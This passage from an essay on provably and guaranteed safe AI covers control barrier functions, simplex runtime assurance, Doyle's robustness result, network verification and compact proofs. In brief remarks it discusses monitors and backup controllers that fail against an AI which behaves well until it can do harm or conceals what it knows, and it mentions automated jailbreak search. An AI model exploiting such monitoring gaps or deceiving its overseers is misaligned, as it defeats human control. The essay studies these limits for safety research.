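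A simplified model can also leave out the failure that matters. Omohundro had cited the container ship that lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024. A commenter replied that proving the ship would keep its power is impossible from basic physics but trivial from a circuit diagram, because power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro agreed that nobody can prevent physical failures in general, but he wanted designers to limit the probability of failures and the damage they cause.

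Ammann's example of a useful simplification was a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The engineers modelled the hardest part, the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledged that this model has no certified limit on its error, but suggested that a monitor could detect a mismatch and switch to a backup controller. That is reasonable in table tennis, where a mistake loses a point, but a backup controller could not undo the infections if a model wrongly cleared a dangerous virus.

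### Ammann's model of viral entry

Ammann went further than Omohundro and tried to show how people could prove something about the biology. She agreed that predicting how often an infected person will cough would take an impossible amount of data and computation. But she argued that knowing a virus cannot enter human cells is enough to guarantee that it cannot infect humans. Scientists would model how each protein the virus makes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can get the virus into a cell, the virus is not dangerous to people.

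Checking pairs of proteins would take far less work than simulating a body. To pick round numbers, a virus with 30 proteins and a list of 3,000 human surface proteins would give 90,000 pairs. Ammann presented the method as a sound over-approximation, because it treats every virus that might enter a cell as dangerous, whether or not it would make anyone ill.

The proof would show that no pair in the model allows entry. To conclude that the virus cannot infect anyone, scientists must also assume that the list of surface proteins is complete, including the variants people carry. The second assumption is that checking pairs is enough, although some viruses use several proteins together. The third is that the calculations never miss a real case of entry. This is the most demanding assumption, because a program that estimates binding correctly 99 per cent of the time is useful but can still miss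 a real case, so it is not sound.

Even with these assumptions, the result would not show that a piece of DNA is harmless. Dickson had pointed out that a sequence can also cause harm if someone inserts it directly into a human cell's DNA, and a toxin can injure people without any virus. Ammann's model therefore covers one important part of the claim that A lies within H.

She acknowledged that the method would rule out some helpful gene therapies, many of which use modified viruses to carry genes into cells. A broader test, which flags any protein likely to bind to human cells, would also catch many useful drugs. She therefore proposed that scientists look for an antibody against each flagged protein and refuse to make the protein only if they find none. Clinics could produce the antibodies on site, and a monitoring network would search for the flagged sequences in DNA from the environment.

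This plan would allow much more research, but it would give up the original guarantee. Machines would make some sequences that might help a virus infect people, and safety would depend on how well the antibodies worked and how quickly clinics could supply them. Ammann called the plan an illustration and said it was too hard for current capabilities. Her model and Omohundro's list could still be combined, with a board using the model to decide what to approve and the machines enforcing the decision.

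### How much of the dispute is misreading

Dickson wrote that engineers and applied mathematicians had understood the limits of formal verification for decades, and he was puzzled that leading advocates had mostly dismissed those limits. Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but said that readers were "getting the implication we intended backwards". He was repeating the 2023 paper's claim that any safety property a system really has can be proved, not claiming that formal methods can guarantee any safety property someone might want. He added that making the proof explicit brings large benefits where practical.

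These are different claims, and critics who attribute the first to him are misreading him. But the second is of little help in biology, because it relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which requires a set of axioms. Engineers can write axioms for a machine's controller, but nobody has written them for the human body, so the theorem does not yet apply to the statement that a DNA sequence is harmless.

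The charge that advocates dismissed known limits is only partly fair. Tegmark and Omohundro listed modelling physical devices and detecting tampering as unsolved problems. But they presented safe DNA synthesis confidently, as one item in a list, and left out the approved list that makes it plausible. Dickson also noted that the Guaranteed Safe AI position paper mentioned the need for data about initial conditions only in a footnote.

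That position paper, which Omohundro co-signed, is also the main evidence that Dickson's reading had some basis. Dickson quoted its proposal to keep the risk of harmful uses of DNA or RNA below a set limit, which requires some way to assess what sequences do. Omohundro's explanation of the 2023 paper does not address that part of the critique. Another commenter accused Dickson of attacking an inflated version of the proposals, and quoted a narrower example from the position paper, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Both could cite the paper in support because it contains both ideas.

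Dickson misdescribed the programme when he wrote that most of its advocates expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero. A commenter pointed out that the position paper allows for limits on the probability of harm, and Ammann rejected the choice between certainty and rough estimates as a false dichotomy. Dickson answered that a 1 per cent risk would be of little interest when adversaries are trying to misuse a machine. He was right, because an adversary can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

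Misreading therefore explains most of the dispute about the machine, and the 2023 paper's vague wording made it easy to misread. Dickson's doubts about tampering still apply to an approved list, but they concern engineering problems of the kind the lock bet was meant to test. The dispute about biology is substantive. Omohundro agreed with the critics that AI could not yet tell which sequences are harmful, while Ammann thought AI could help people build useful partial models. Omohundro and the critics also disagree about how useful a verified machine is if fallible people decide what it may produce.

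Some of the sharpest doubts again came from people who like formal methods. One commenter, who called himself a great proponent of code that carries its own proofs, thought it feasible to prove that a program resists attack. But he thought that proving the program poses no threat to anything else was far beyond any known technique, because the proof would have to cover every way the rest of the world could be harmed. He expected the same problem to be much harder for DNA. Another commenter, writing about chip design, reported that engineers can formally verify only small parts of a chip and test the rest with random inputs. Familiarity with verification seems to have made both commenters more precise about where proofs work. Omohundro and Tegmark's confidence that people can model the physical world precisely probably comes at least as much from their training in physics as from formal methods.

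## Control theory: guarantees that depend on a model of the system

Control engineers have proved things about physical machines for decades, so their work is a good test of Tegmark and Omohundro's confidence that people can model the physical world precisely. Guaranteed Safe AI has only one author with a doctorate in control, Alessandro Abate, but much of the architecture it proposes, including the monitor and the backup system, is ordinary control engineering. Control engineers have also given some of the clearest warnings about guarantees that depend on a model of the system.

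### Safe sets and barrier functions

Control theorists took their definition of safety from computer science. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace it to Leslie Lamport, who introduced it for computer programs in 1977. Safety means that bad things never happen, while liveness means that good things eventually do. Ames and colleagues say control theorists had paid much more attention to their own version of liveness, using Lyapunov functions to show that a system settles at its target.

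To prove safety, an engineer describes the system's state at each moment as a list of numbers, x. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, x contains the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The engineer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or more in every acceptable state and negative in all others. The acceptable states form the safe set, and the system is safe if, whenever it starts in this set, it stays there.

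The barrier condition is ḣ(x) ≥ −αh(x), where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. It allows h to fall, but the maximum rate shrinks as the system approaches the edge of the safe set. If α is 0.5 per second, h may fall by up to 10 units a second when it is 20, up to 1 when it is 2, and not at all when it is 0. After t seconds, h is therefore at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

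The function h is a control barrier function if the machine's controls can satisfy this condition in every state. Ames and colleagues showed that, under some technical conditions, any controller that always satisfies it keeps the system in the safe set. Engineers can apply the result without replacing their existing controller. At each moment, a small calculation finds the command that satisfies the condition and is closest to the controller's original command. The controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, as can the AI in Omohundro's gatekeeper design. Ames and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated robot walking across stepping stones and on small wheeled robots that kept to their lane.

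### A braking proof on dry road and on ice

Distance to the obstacle is a poor choice of h for a car, because a car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second has not crashed yet but can no longer stop in time. Ames and colleagues describe a general remedy. The engineer picks an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and sets h to the smallest margin that would remain at any point during it.

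A car with speed v, reaction delay t and deceleration a has a stopping distance of vt + v²/(2a), and h is the distance to the obstacle minus this stopping distance. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and 40 metres while braking, or 50 metres in total. If the controller always keeps h at or above zero, the car provably never hits a stationary obstacle.

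On ice, the car may decelerate at only 2 m/s². Braking then takes 100 metres, and the car needs 110 metres in total, including the distance it travels while reacting. If it starts to react 50 metres from the obstacle, it hits it at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h). The proof is still valid, but it assumes a deceleration that the car cannot reach on ice.

Designers can account for the ice by assuming 2 m/s² everywhere, which is a sound over-approximation for any road with at least that much grip. But this requires longer gaps between cars, which reduces the number a lane can carry. If cars 5 metres long travel at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,300 an hour with gaps of 50 metres and about 630 with gaps of 110 metres. Grip could be even lower, and at 1 m/s² the car would need 210 metres.

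Control researchers have studied this weakness for a long time. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to systems whose equations differ somewhat from the model. Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of its safe set, and point out that their controllers then bring it back. That helps a car only if it can brake harder, and on ice it is already braking as hard as the road allows.

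The same problem came up in a debate about provable AI safety. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a post on LessWrong, proposed letting a neural network drive while simple, verified code blocks any action that breaks formal rules of safe driving. The rules came from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which set out to define minimum safety requirements for every self-driving car. A car that follows them can still be hit, but it does not cause the crash. The post originally claimed that if all cars followed the rules, accidents would happen only when the cars' sensors were wrong.

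A commenter called this a total misrepresentation. He wrote that the road might be more slippery than the car's braking estimate assumes, or that the car might misread the road's layout. He later added that the Mobileye paper assumes that pedestrians follow the rules too. The post's author replied that slippery roads are a matter for traditional engineering analysis, which estimates failure rates, and that researchers already work on detecting bad weather. The author also added a list of exceptions to the post. The reply is reasonable, but it means that part of the guarantee depends on measured estimates.

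### Taking control away from an unverified controller

In the simplex architecture, a complicated, unverified controller runs the system until it is about to do something irreversible. A decision module then switches to a simple, verified controller. For the car, the complicated controller might be a neural network and the simple one might only brake. The decision module has to check whether the simple controller could still prevent a crash after the next moment, because the car could be safe at that moment but already unable to stop in time.

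In the original version, designers have to prove in advance that the simple backup controller works, which is difficult for systems with complicated equations. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement. At each step, the complicated controller proposes a command, and the backup controller proposes a whole plan that begins with that command and ends in a safe state, such as stopped at the side of the road. The decision module checks the plan against a model of the system. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan that passed.

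The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces a plan only with one it has checked, so a safe plan is always available. This holds even if both controllers are faulty. In one case study, 15 simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks had to cross a circle, and two collided. With the decision module, the aircraft kept 1,500 feet apart and moved in a pattern like a roundabout.

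Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this architecture to answer two objections. Dickson wrote that guarantees would at best cover short periods. Ammann replies that the powerful AI needs checking only a couple of steps ahead, as long as the backup can recover from wherever those steps lead. To critics who doubt that anyone can specify safety, she replies that it is easier to verify that the system can recover than that it is safe in some complete sense.

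Her first reply is correct about the powerful AI, but the backup plan still has to be safe indefinitely. A car can easily stay safe by parking, and aircraft can circle on separate paths until a person intervenes. An electrical grid, which Ammann named as a good use for GSAI, has no equally harmless resting state, because a blackout can kill people. Her second reply reduces the work of specification, but someone still has to decide which states the system must be able to avoid.

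The architecture also depends on the model. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that checking plans under uncertainty requires an accurate model, but add that "we do not view it as overly burdensome", because traditional control design requires one too. That is fair for aircraft, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts anyone can build an accurate model of a home or a laboratory. Here the habits of a field do seem to affect judgement, since control researchers treat having an accurate model as a normal starting point, while he regards getting one as the main obstacle.

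### Monitoring the assumptions

On ice, the decision module would approve a plan to stop within 50 metres, because the plan works in its model. Designers need a separate runtime monitor, like the one in the GSAI architecture, to detect that the model is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds's remark that a guarantee would make monitoring pointless overlooks that the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. Someone can be certain that a car braking at 5 m/s² will not hit the obstacle and still want to check whether the car brakes that hard.

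The car also shows that a monitor may achieve little. While the car brakes at the predicted 5 m/s², its stopping distance shrinks as fast as the distance to the obstacle, so h stays constant. On ice at 20 m/s, h falls by 12 metres per second. A monitor would detect this almost at once, but by then the car has 40 metres left and needs 100. The backup can't help, because all it does is brake. To be useful, the monitor has to detect the ice earlier, for example from the air temperature or from slight wheel slip in normal driving, and slow the car in advance.

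Monitoring protects people from a wrong model of the system only if the error shows up in time and the backup does not rely on the same mistaken assumption. Neither condition is certain to hold for an advanced AI, especially one that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm.

### Doyle's three-word abstract

In the 1970s many control theorists worked on the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. It assumes that the system's equations are linear and that its noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve). A Kalman filter estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and the regulator applies feedback based on that estimate. If the model is right, this feedback provably minimises a quadratic cost.

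Other researchers had recently shown that a similar regulator, which measures the state exactly and so needs no filter, also tolerates some errors in the model. For instance, it keeps the system stable even if the motor or valve it controls is only half as strong as the model assumes. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such safety margin is guaranteed once the regulator includes the filter.

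He proved this with a small example. Let m be the true strength of the control action divided by its strength in the model, so that m = 1 if the model is exact. The system can be stable only if m < 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ), f = 2 + √(4 + q), σ is the intensity of the noise that the designer assumes, and q is the weight that the designer gives to deviations from the target. If σ and q are both 60, then d and f are both 10, and the system is unstable if the control action is 1 per cent stronger than modelled. If σ and q are both about 10,000, the system is unstable if the control action is just 0.01 per cent stronger than modelled. Engineers had often raised settings like these because they believed this made their designs less sensitive to errors.

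The proof of optimality was correct, but it did not cover systems that differed slightly from the model. Doyle concluded that designers had to test the margins of each design. He and others later developed robust control, in which engineers prove stability for a whole range of models. His result therefore supports using the over-approximations that GSAI researchers want, rather than trusting a proof about one exact model. In defining GSAI, Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but they ask for a conservative over-approximation only "if feasible". Without one, a GSAI proof, like the proof of optimality, could fail to cover a real system that differs slightly from the model.

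### Leveson on accidents without a failure

Robust control allows for values that differ from those in the model, but a model can also leave out the cause of an accident. Nancy Leveson, who signed the 1989 letter against Fetzer, has worked mainly on this problem. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

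She treats safety as a control problem in which the controllers include managers and regulators as well as software and pilots. Accidents happen when these controllers together fail to keep the system within safe limits. She and her colleagues based STPA on this idea, and engineers use the method to search a design for unsafe control. In a column about certification in Communications of the ACM, the method's creators explain that older methods are not enough because they look for components that fail, while in many software-related accidents every component does what its designers specified.

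In a well-known example from 1993, an Airbus A320 overran a wet runway in Warsaw and two people died. The A320 uses spoilers and reverse thrust to slow down after landing. Because using them in flight would be dangerous, the software allowed them only when the wheels indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft landed on one side first, and the other main wheels touched down about nine seconds later. The software blocked both systems for most of that time. This behaviour met the software's requirements, so a proof that the software met them would have succeeded.

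The column gives no figures for its claim about software accidents, and its writers have an interest in promoting their own method. But MacKenzie attributed a large share of computer-related deaths to the interaction between people and computers, which is consistent with the claim.

GSAI researchers can answer that their world model is supposed to include the runway, whereas ordinary program verification covers only the code. The column's reply would be that no formal model covers both an engineered system and the people who operate it. The column also warns that formal languages make requirements harder to review for experts from other fields, who are often the ones able to spot a dangerous mistake. GSAI researchers have not answered this objection. Ammann considers formal specifications easier for many people to examine because they are explicit. Researchers could test these claims by planting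 the same errors in two versions of a set of requirements, one in logic and one in plain language, and counting how many a group of pilots or doctors finds in each.

### Dietterich's objection

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, recommended Leveson's work in a comment on the self-driving post. He also made the stronger claim that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". In an open world, a system may encounter kinds of things its designers never considered.

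Dietterich considers one part of the perception problem solved, because a car that has seen thousands of cyclists in fog can learn how often it misjudges them. The car must also recognise when it sees something unlike anything in its training data. To do this, its neural network must represent unfamiliar things differently from familiar ones. If the network represents a new type of electric scooter in the same way as a parked bicycle, no later check can tell them apart. Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee that a representation will keep such things separate. Prediction raises the same difficulty, because people riding new kinds of vehicle move in ways the car has never observed.

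His conclusion is correct if a proof must hold without assumptions about what the car may meet, but it is less of a problem for a cautious design. A car that stops for every solid object does not need to identify them, although it still needs sensors that detect them all and a limit on how fast they can move. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a related approach. The computer scientist Sayan Mitra and his colleagues calculate how large a network's errors can be before the vehicle becomes unsafe, then provide a statistical guarantee of how well the network stays within that limit. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method on a drone landing on an aircraft carrier. But statistics from past landings can't show how the network will respond to something new.

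The post's author agreed that safety in an open world cannot be proved in general, and said the post claimed only that a car could avoid causing accidents. Dietterich then suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that is proved if a list of assumptions holds, and measuring its progress by how far researchers shorten the list. The author changed the post's title accordingly. They had disagreed more about what the word "provable" implies than about what proofs can do.

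In his lecture *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, given a few months after Ammann's post, Dietterich (2025) presented safety in open worlds as a form of control, in which engineers watch for anomalies, near misses and departures from the conditions they designed for, and then change the system. He wrote on one slide, "Design is never finished". He had warned in his comment that budget cuts and staff turnover often threaten this work more than new kinds of object do. Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had thus adopted much of Leveson's control-based view of safety, and control engineers already accept his reason for rejecting unconditional proofs.

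### What control researchers would apply to generative AI

Some control researchers want to apply their methods to the language models that Ammann considers too open-ended for GSAI. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue that developers should not judge a chatbot's answers one at a time, because harm often develops over a conversation. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Advice to put a bowl in the microwave sounds harmless, but the child might choose a metal one. Like the car one metre from the wall, the conversation can become dangerous before anything has gone wrong. A safety filter that predicts such outcomes would change the answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

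The filter looks ahead by treating the conversation as a game against an imagined adversary, who chooses the worst thing the person might plausibly do next. Each state has a safety margin, which is negative if there is harm. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur from there if the AI acts as safely as possible and the adversary as harmfully as possible. States with a value of zero or more form the safe set. As in the simplex architecture, a monitor checks each proposed answer and substitutes a cautious one if the original would lead out of this set. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the system then stays in the safe set whatever the underlying AI proposes, as long as people behave within the range the designers allowed for.

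Choosing this range is like choosing between 5 and 2 m/s² for the car. If the adversary can do anything, almost no advice is safe and the chatbot becomes useless. If the designers exclude reckless behaviour, the guarantee does not cover reckless users. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that language models, which have learned a great deal about how people behave, will help designers set realistic limits. They therefore expect safety assurances to improve as AI becomes more capable.

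A more serious limitation is that z is the AI's own internal picture of the situation. Control engineers have so far built such filters for machines whose state consists of a few independently measurable physical quantities, such as position and speed. A chatbot cannot measure whether a remark has hurt someone. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the AI never enters a state it classifies as harmful, and the AI may fail to recognise harm to a person. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge this restriction. They offer what they call anecdotal evidence that models can recognise everyday dangers: GPT-4 noticed the risks in a conversation about microwaving popcorn. Such examples reveal little about an AI that conceals what it knows, which is one of the cases that most worries GSAI researchers.

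Bajcsy and Fisac also expect that learned components "will likely limit us to statistical assurances in the foreseeable future". They write that a certificate in other branches of engineering can rule out catastrophe completely as long as its assumptions hold, whereas a statistical assurance leaves room for very rare disasters. Bajcsy and Fisac accept this weaker guarantee for chatbots, which Ammann gave up to keep the stronger kind.

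## Proving bounds on neural networks: worst-case and average-case thinking

Bajcsy and Fisac settled for statistical assurances because their safety filter relies on learned components. A stronger assurance would need a proven bound on what a neural network can output. Hatfield-Dodds called the weights of large networks intractable to reason about. The discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro's project list, contains a more precise argument for why.

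### The argument about intervals

Hatfield-Dodds had offered to bet against a library of machine-learning methods with provable bounds, partly because graphics processors can give different answers to the same calculation. Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and may combine them in a different order each time.

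Omohundro replied that a proof does not need to predict the exact result. At every step, a program can track an interval that is certain to contain the true value, and the proof then only has to show that the final interval does not overlap the unsafe region. For example, if one number lies in [a, b] and another in [c, d], their sum lies in [a + c, b + d] and their difference in [a − d, b − c]. The result is a sound over-approximation of the arithmetic, whatever order the processor performs the operations in.

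Another commenter objected that this would fail on the systems people use. For a model like Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters and 8-bit numbers, the intervals would become too wide to rule anything out. The commenter thought a useful bound would require assuming that rounding errors are random and that no adversary chooses them.

Omohundro agreed that intervals can become far too wide and gave a simple example. The function f(x) = x − x, with x in [0, 1], always equals 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as unrelated, so it allows for 0 − 1 and 1 − 0 and returns [−1, 1]. One remedy is to keep track of the fact that both copies are the same number. Another is to split the input range. With ten pieces of width 0.1, the result shrinks to [−0.1, 0.1]. Omohundro expected AI theorem provers such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof to find accurate bounds by more sophisticated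 methods.

The commenter answered that keeping track of every correlation takes exponential time. Splitting the input ranges does too. For a function of 4,096 inputs, halving each range once produces 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

### Ten layers, worked through

A rough calculation shows how quickly the intervals grow. Suppose a layer takes in 4,096 numbers and passes 4,096 numbers to the next layer. It computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight of 1/64 or −1/64 and adding the results, with a different pattern of signs for each output. Networks often start training with weights of about this size, because they keep signals from growing or fading as they pass through the network.

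If each input has an interval of width w, each output has an interval of width 4,096 × w/64, or 64w. Over ten layers, the width grows by a factor of 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸. An initial interval one billionth wide becomes about a billion wide.

Now suppose that the input errors are random and independent, with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. The variances add up, so the variance of each output error is 4,096 × σ²/64², which is σ². The layer therefore doesn't change the typical size of the error, which is still about σ after ten layers.

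For layers this simple, we can also calculate the true worst case. Ten layers that only multiply and add are equivalent to one layer, whose weights are the product of the ten tables of weights. If the signs are random, the combined weights are also about 1/64 in size, and an adversary who chooses every input error can widen an output's range by a factor of about 51. Almost all of the 10¹⁸ therefore comes from the same mistake as in x − x, because the method treats the numbers in the middle layers as if they could vary independently, when they all depend on the same inputs. Omohundro was right that much of the blow-up comes from the method rather than the network.

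Real networks are harder because they apply a non-linear step between layers, which rules out simply multiplying the tables together. The most common such step in small networks, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which never widens an interval. Real networks also rescale their signals, training gives the weights a structure that random signs lack, and rounding adds new errors in every layer. The three growth factors (1, 51 and 10¹⁸) illustrate the gap between the methods and are not estimates for any real model.

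One of the commenter's objections would remain however much proof methods improved, because "you can't prove a false statement". The commenter believed that someone who controlled the order of the additions in a large model could steer it into dangerous behaviour. If so, the model is dangerous in the worst case, and a perfect theorem prover would only confirm that. Nobody in the discussion tested this belief, but it is plausible, because a language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and a tiny error that tips a near-tie between two words can change everything that follows.

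Omohundro had already conceded, in the same comment as his x − x example, that bounding transformers might not be fruitful. He relied instead on the gatekeeper design, in which the proof concerns what the AI produces, such as a program, a control policy or a "simple network". This avoids the blow-up in the large model, but only if something simple enough to verify can perform the task.

### Two reactions to an unknown error

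Researchers trained in verification usually try to bound an error of unknown size and direction, because a proof has to hold even if all the errors push the same way. People who train large models in 8-bit arithmetic see that the errors mostly cancel and the models still work, so they tend to treat the errors as noise. In the ten-layer example, bounding the errors suggests that the network is uncontrollable, while averaging them suggests that there is nothing to worry about.

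The choice between worst-case and average-case analysis depends mainly on who controls the errors. A processor that adds numbers in an unpredictable order has no goal, so it is reasonable to treat its errors as random. An attacker who edits an image pixel by pixel can make every change push in the harmful direction, so the average effect of random changes is of little use in predicting the damage.

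The participants' views did not divide neatly by training, though. Omohundro is a physicist, and physics students learn early to combine independent errors by adding their squares, as in the average-case calculation. He still chose enclosures, probably because he expects powerful AI to attack every weakness. The commenter who wanted to assume randomness also considered the worst case, and concluded that it was too bad to defend against by proof.

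### Certified defences and the people who built them

Many machine-learning researchers took up proofs because of attacks on images. By 2014 they knew that a change too small for people to notice could make a network misread a picture. They invented defences, but other researchers soon broke most of them. Certified defences were meant to end this cycle by proving that no change up to a given size would fool the network.

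Two groups published influential versions in 2018. Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang trained a small network to read handwritten digits and certified that an attacker who changed each pixel by up to a tenth of its full range could not raise the error rate above 35 per cent. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter brought the certified figure below 5.8 per cent for attacks of the same size. Both groups avoided loose bounds by including the bound in the training, which made the network easy to verify as well as accurate.

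Kolter then moved towards average-case methods within the same field. In 2019 he, Jeremy Cohen and Elan Rosenfeld published an analysis of randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label the network gives most often. A theorem converts that label's lead over the others into a distance within which no attack can change the result. The theorem doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the method worked on far larger networks. But sampling can only estimate the lead, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

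Both men later did prominent empirical work on language models. Kolter co-wrote a 2023 paper that used automated search to find strings of characters that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. In 2024 he became chair of the OpenAI board's safety committee. Steinhardt co-wrote a study of why safety training fails to stop such attacks, and in 2024 he co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for inspecting AI systems.

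Both men changed subject, but we can't infer from their careers why they did, or whether either lost faith in proofs. The field's problems had also changed. A small change to a pixel has an obvious mathematical definition, but an attacker can reword a harmful request completely, and no one has an equally good definition of the set of requests with the same meaning.

Huan Zhang, by contrast, still works on verification. He was a lead author on CROWN, another 2018 method for certifying networks, and his team at the University of Illinois now builds the field's leading tool. Their shared technical background cannot explain why researchers who worked on nearly the same problem in the same year went on to different kinds of work.

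### What network verifiers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven tools performed on a common set of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs and a property the outputs should have. The tool must either prove the property for every input in the range or find an input that violates it, within a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

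Zhang's team won with a tool called α,β-CROWN. It solved 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. For each number in the network, the tool records two linear formulas in the network's inputs, a lower bound and an upper bound. This avoids the mistake in x − x, which cancels to 0 when x is written as a formula. ReLU still makes the bounds somewhat loose, because no straight line can follow the bend in its graph. If a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, for example, the best straight upper bound allows an output of 0.5 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. The tool can remove this looseness by treating negative and positive inputs as separate cases, but each split can double the number of cases.

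The organisers' problems varied widely in size. The tools did not solve all of them, so the sizes show what researchers are attempting.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 30 | Variants of a sentence get the same label |
| Aircraft collision adviser | 13,000 | 5 | The advice meets safety rules |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny pixel changes do not alter the label |
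| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The output stays on one side of a given number |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 | Pixel changes do not alter the label |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A network with 67 million parameters but only two inputs can be manageable, because a tool can divide the square of possible inputs into small pieces. The vision transformers are small but have thousands of inputs. Their design is the closest to that of language models, though Llama 3's largest version has about five million times as many parameters as they do. Their designers limited them to two or three layers to make verification more feasible, and they label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

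The properties are also modest. In one set of problems, a robot's camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the tool must show that the network still recognises the object in view. The sentence filter is closer to the concerns of AI safety, since one version detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. But a separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the filter receives only that list. The tool proves that the filter gives the right label to every point in a box around the lists for known variants of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, or a new wording whose list falls outside the box.

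The rounding problem that worried Hatfield-Dodds also arose in the competition. The organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, which they had not noticed in earlier years. They therefore scored the main part twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed violating the property by up to one millionth. Excluding SobolBox, which bases its "safe" verdicts on sampling, the other six tools gave 7 wrong or unsupported answers under the strict rule and 58 under the looser one, although α,β-CROWN gave none under either. Tools can apply Omohundro's remedy of enclosing the rounding errors, and PyRAT's developers say their tool does this. PyRAT, which came third, gave no wrong or unsupported answers under the strict rule and two under the looser one.

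A gatekeeper would need more than a verdict from these tools, because verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. The organisers include problems with hidden counterexamples to catch tools that wrongly report success. Kaulen and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring every "safe" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program could check.

The results fit Omohundro's fallback position better than his original one. One set of problems uses networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters as safety certificates for control systems, much like the barrier functions that control engineers write by hand. The tool has to check such a certificate over every possible state of the system, but each state consists of only two to six numbers. Verification is within reach for small networks that steer well-understood machines, but not for large language models. Faster computers alone will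 not change this, because the number of cases grows exponentially.

### Compact proofs from understanding a network

General-purpose verifiers analyse a network's weights without using information about what the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first working out how the network does its task. They used mechanistic interpretability, which attempts to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm people can understand. Jason Gross was well suited to combine interpretability with proof, since he had written his doctorate on machine-checked proofs and helped build verified cryptographic code that Google's Chrome browser uses.

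The team trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. The team found that the networks all worked roughly the same way. A network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the whole number just below it, so it gives about 230,000 times as much attention to 30 as to 20. It then copies the number it attends to most.

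There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and the simplest proof runs the network on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy but becomes infeasible for longer lists. A shorter proof uses the structure of the network to show that checking lists with at most three different numbers is enough. If the network gets simpler lists such as 5, 40, 5, 23 and 17, 40, 17, 23 right, it must also get 5, 40, 17, 23 right. Still shorter proofs use the team's explanation of what the network does and assume the worst about every part the explanation leaves out.

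| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the network works | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

Some other proofs of about the same length as the last one guaranteed almost nothing, mainly because of what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The table of numbers that determines attention has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole table with that pattern causes little error. But the table is itself a product of several smaller tables. When the team simplified each of those separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too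 large, which made the guarantee worthless. The same thing happens to the intervals in the ten-layer example, but this network had only one layer.

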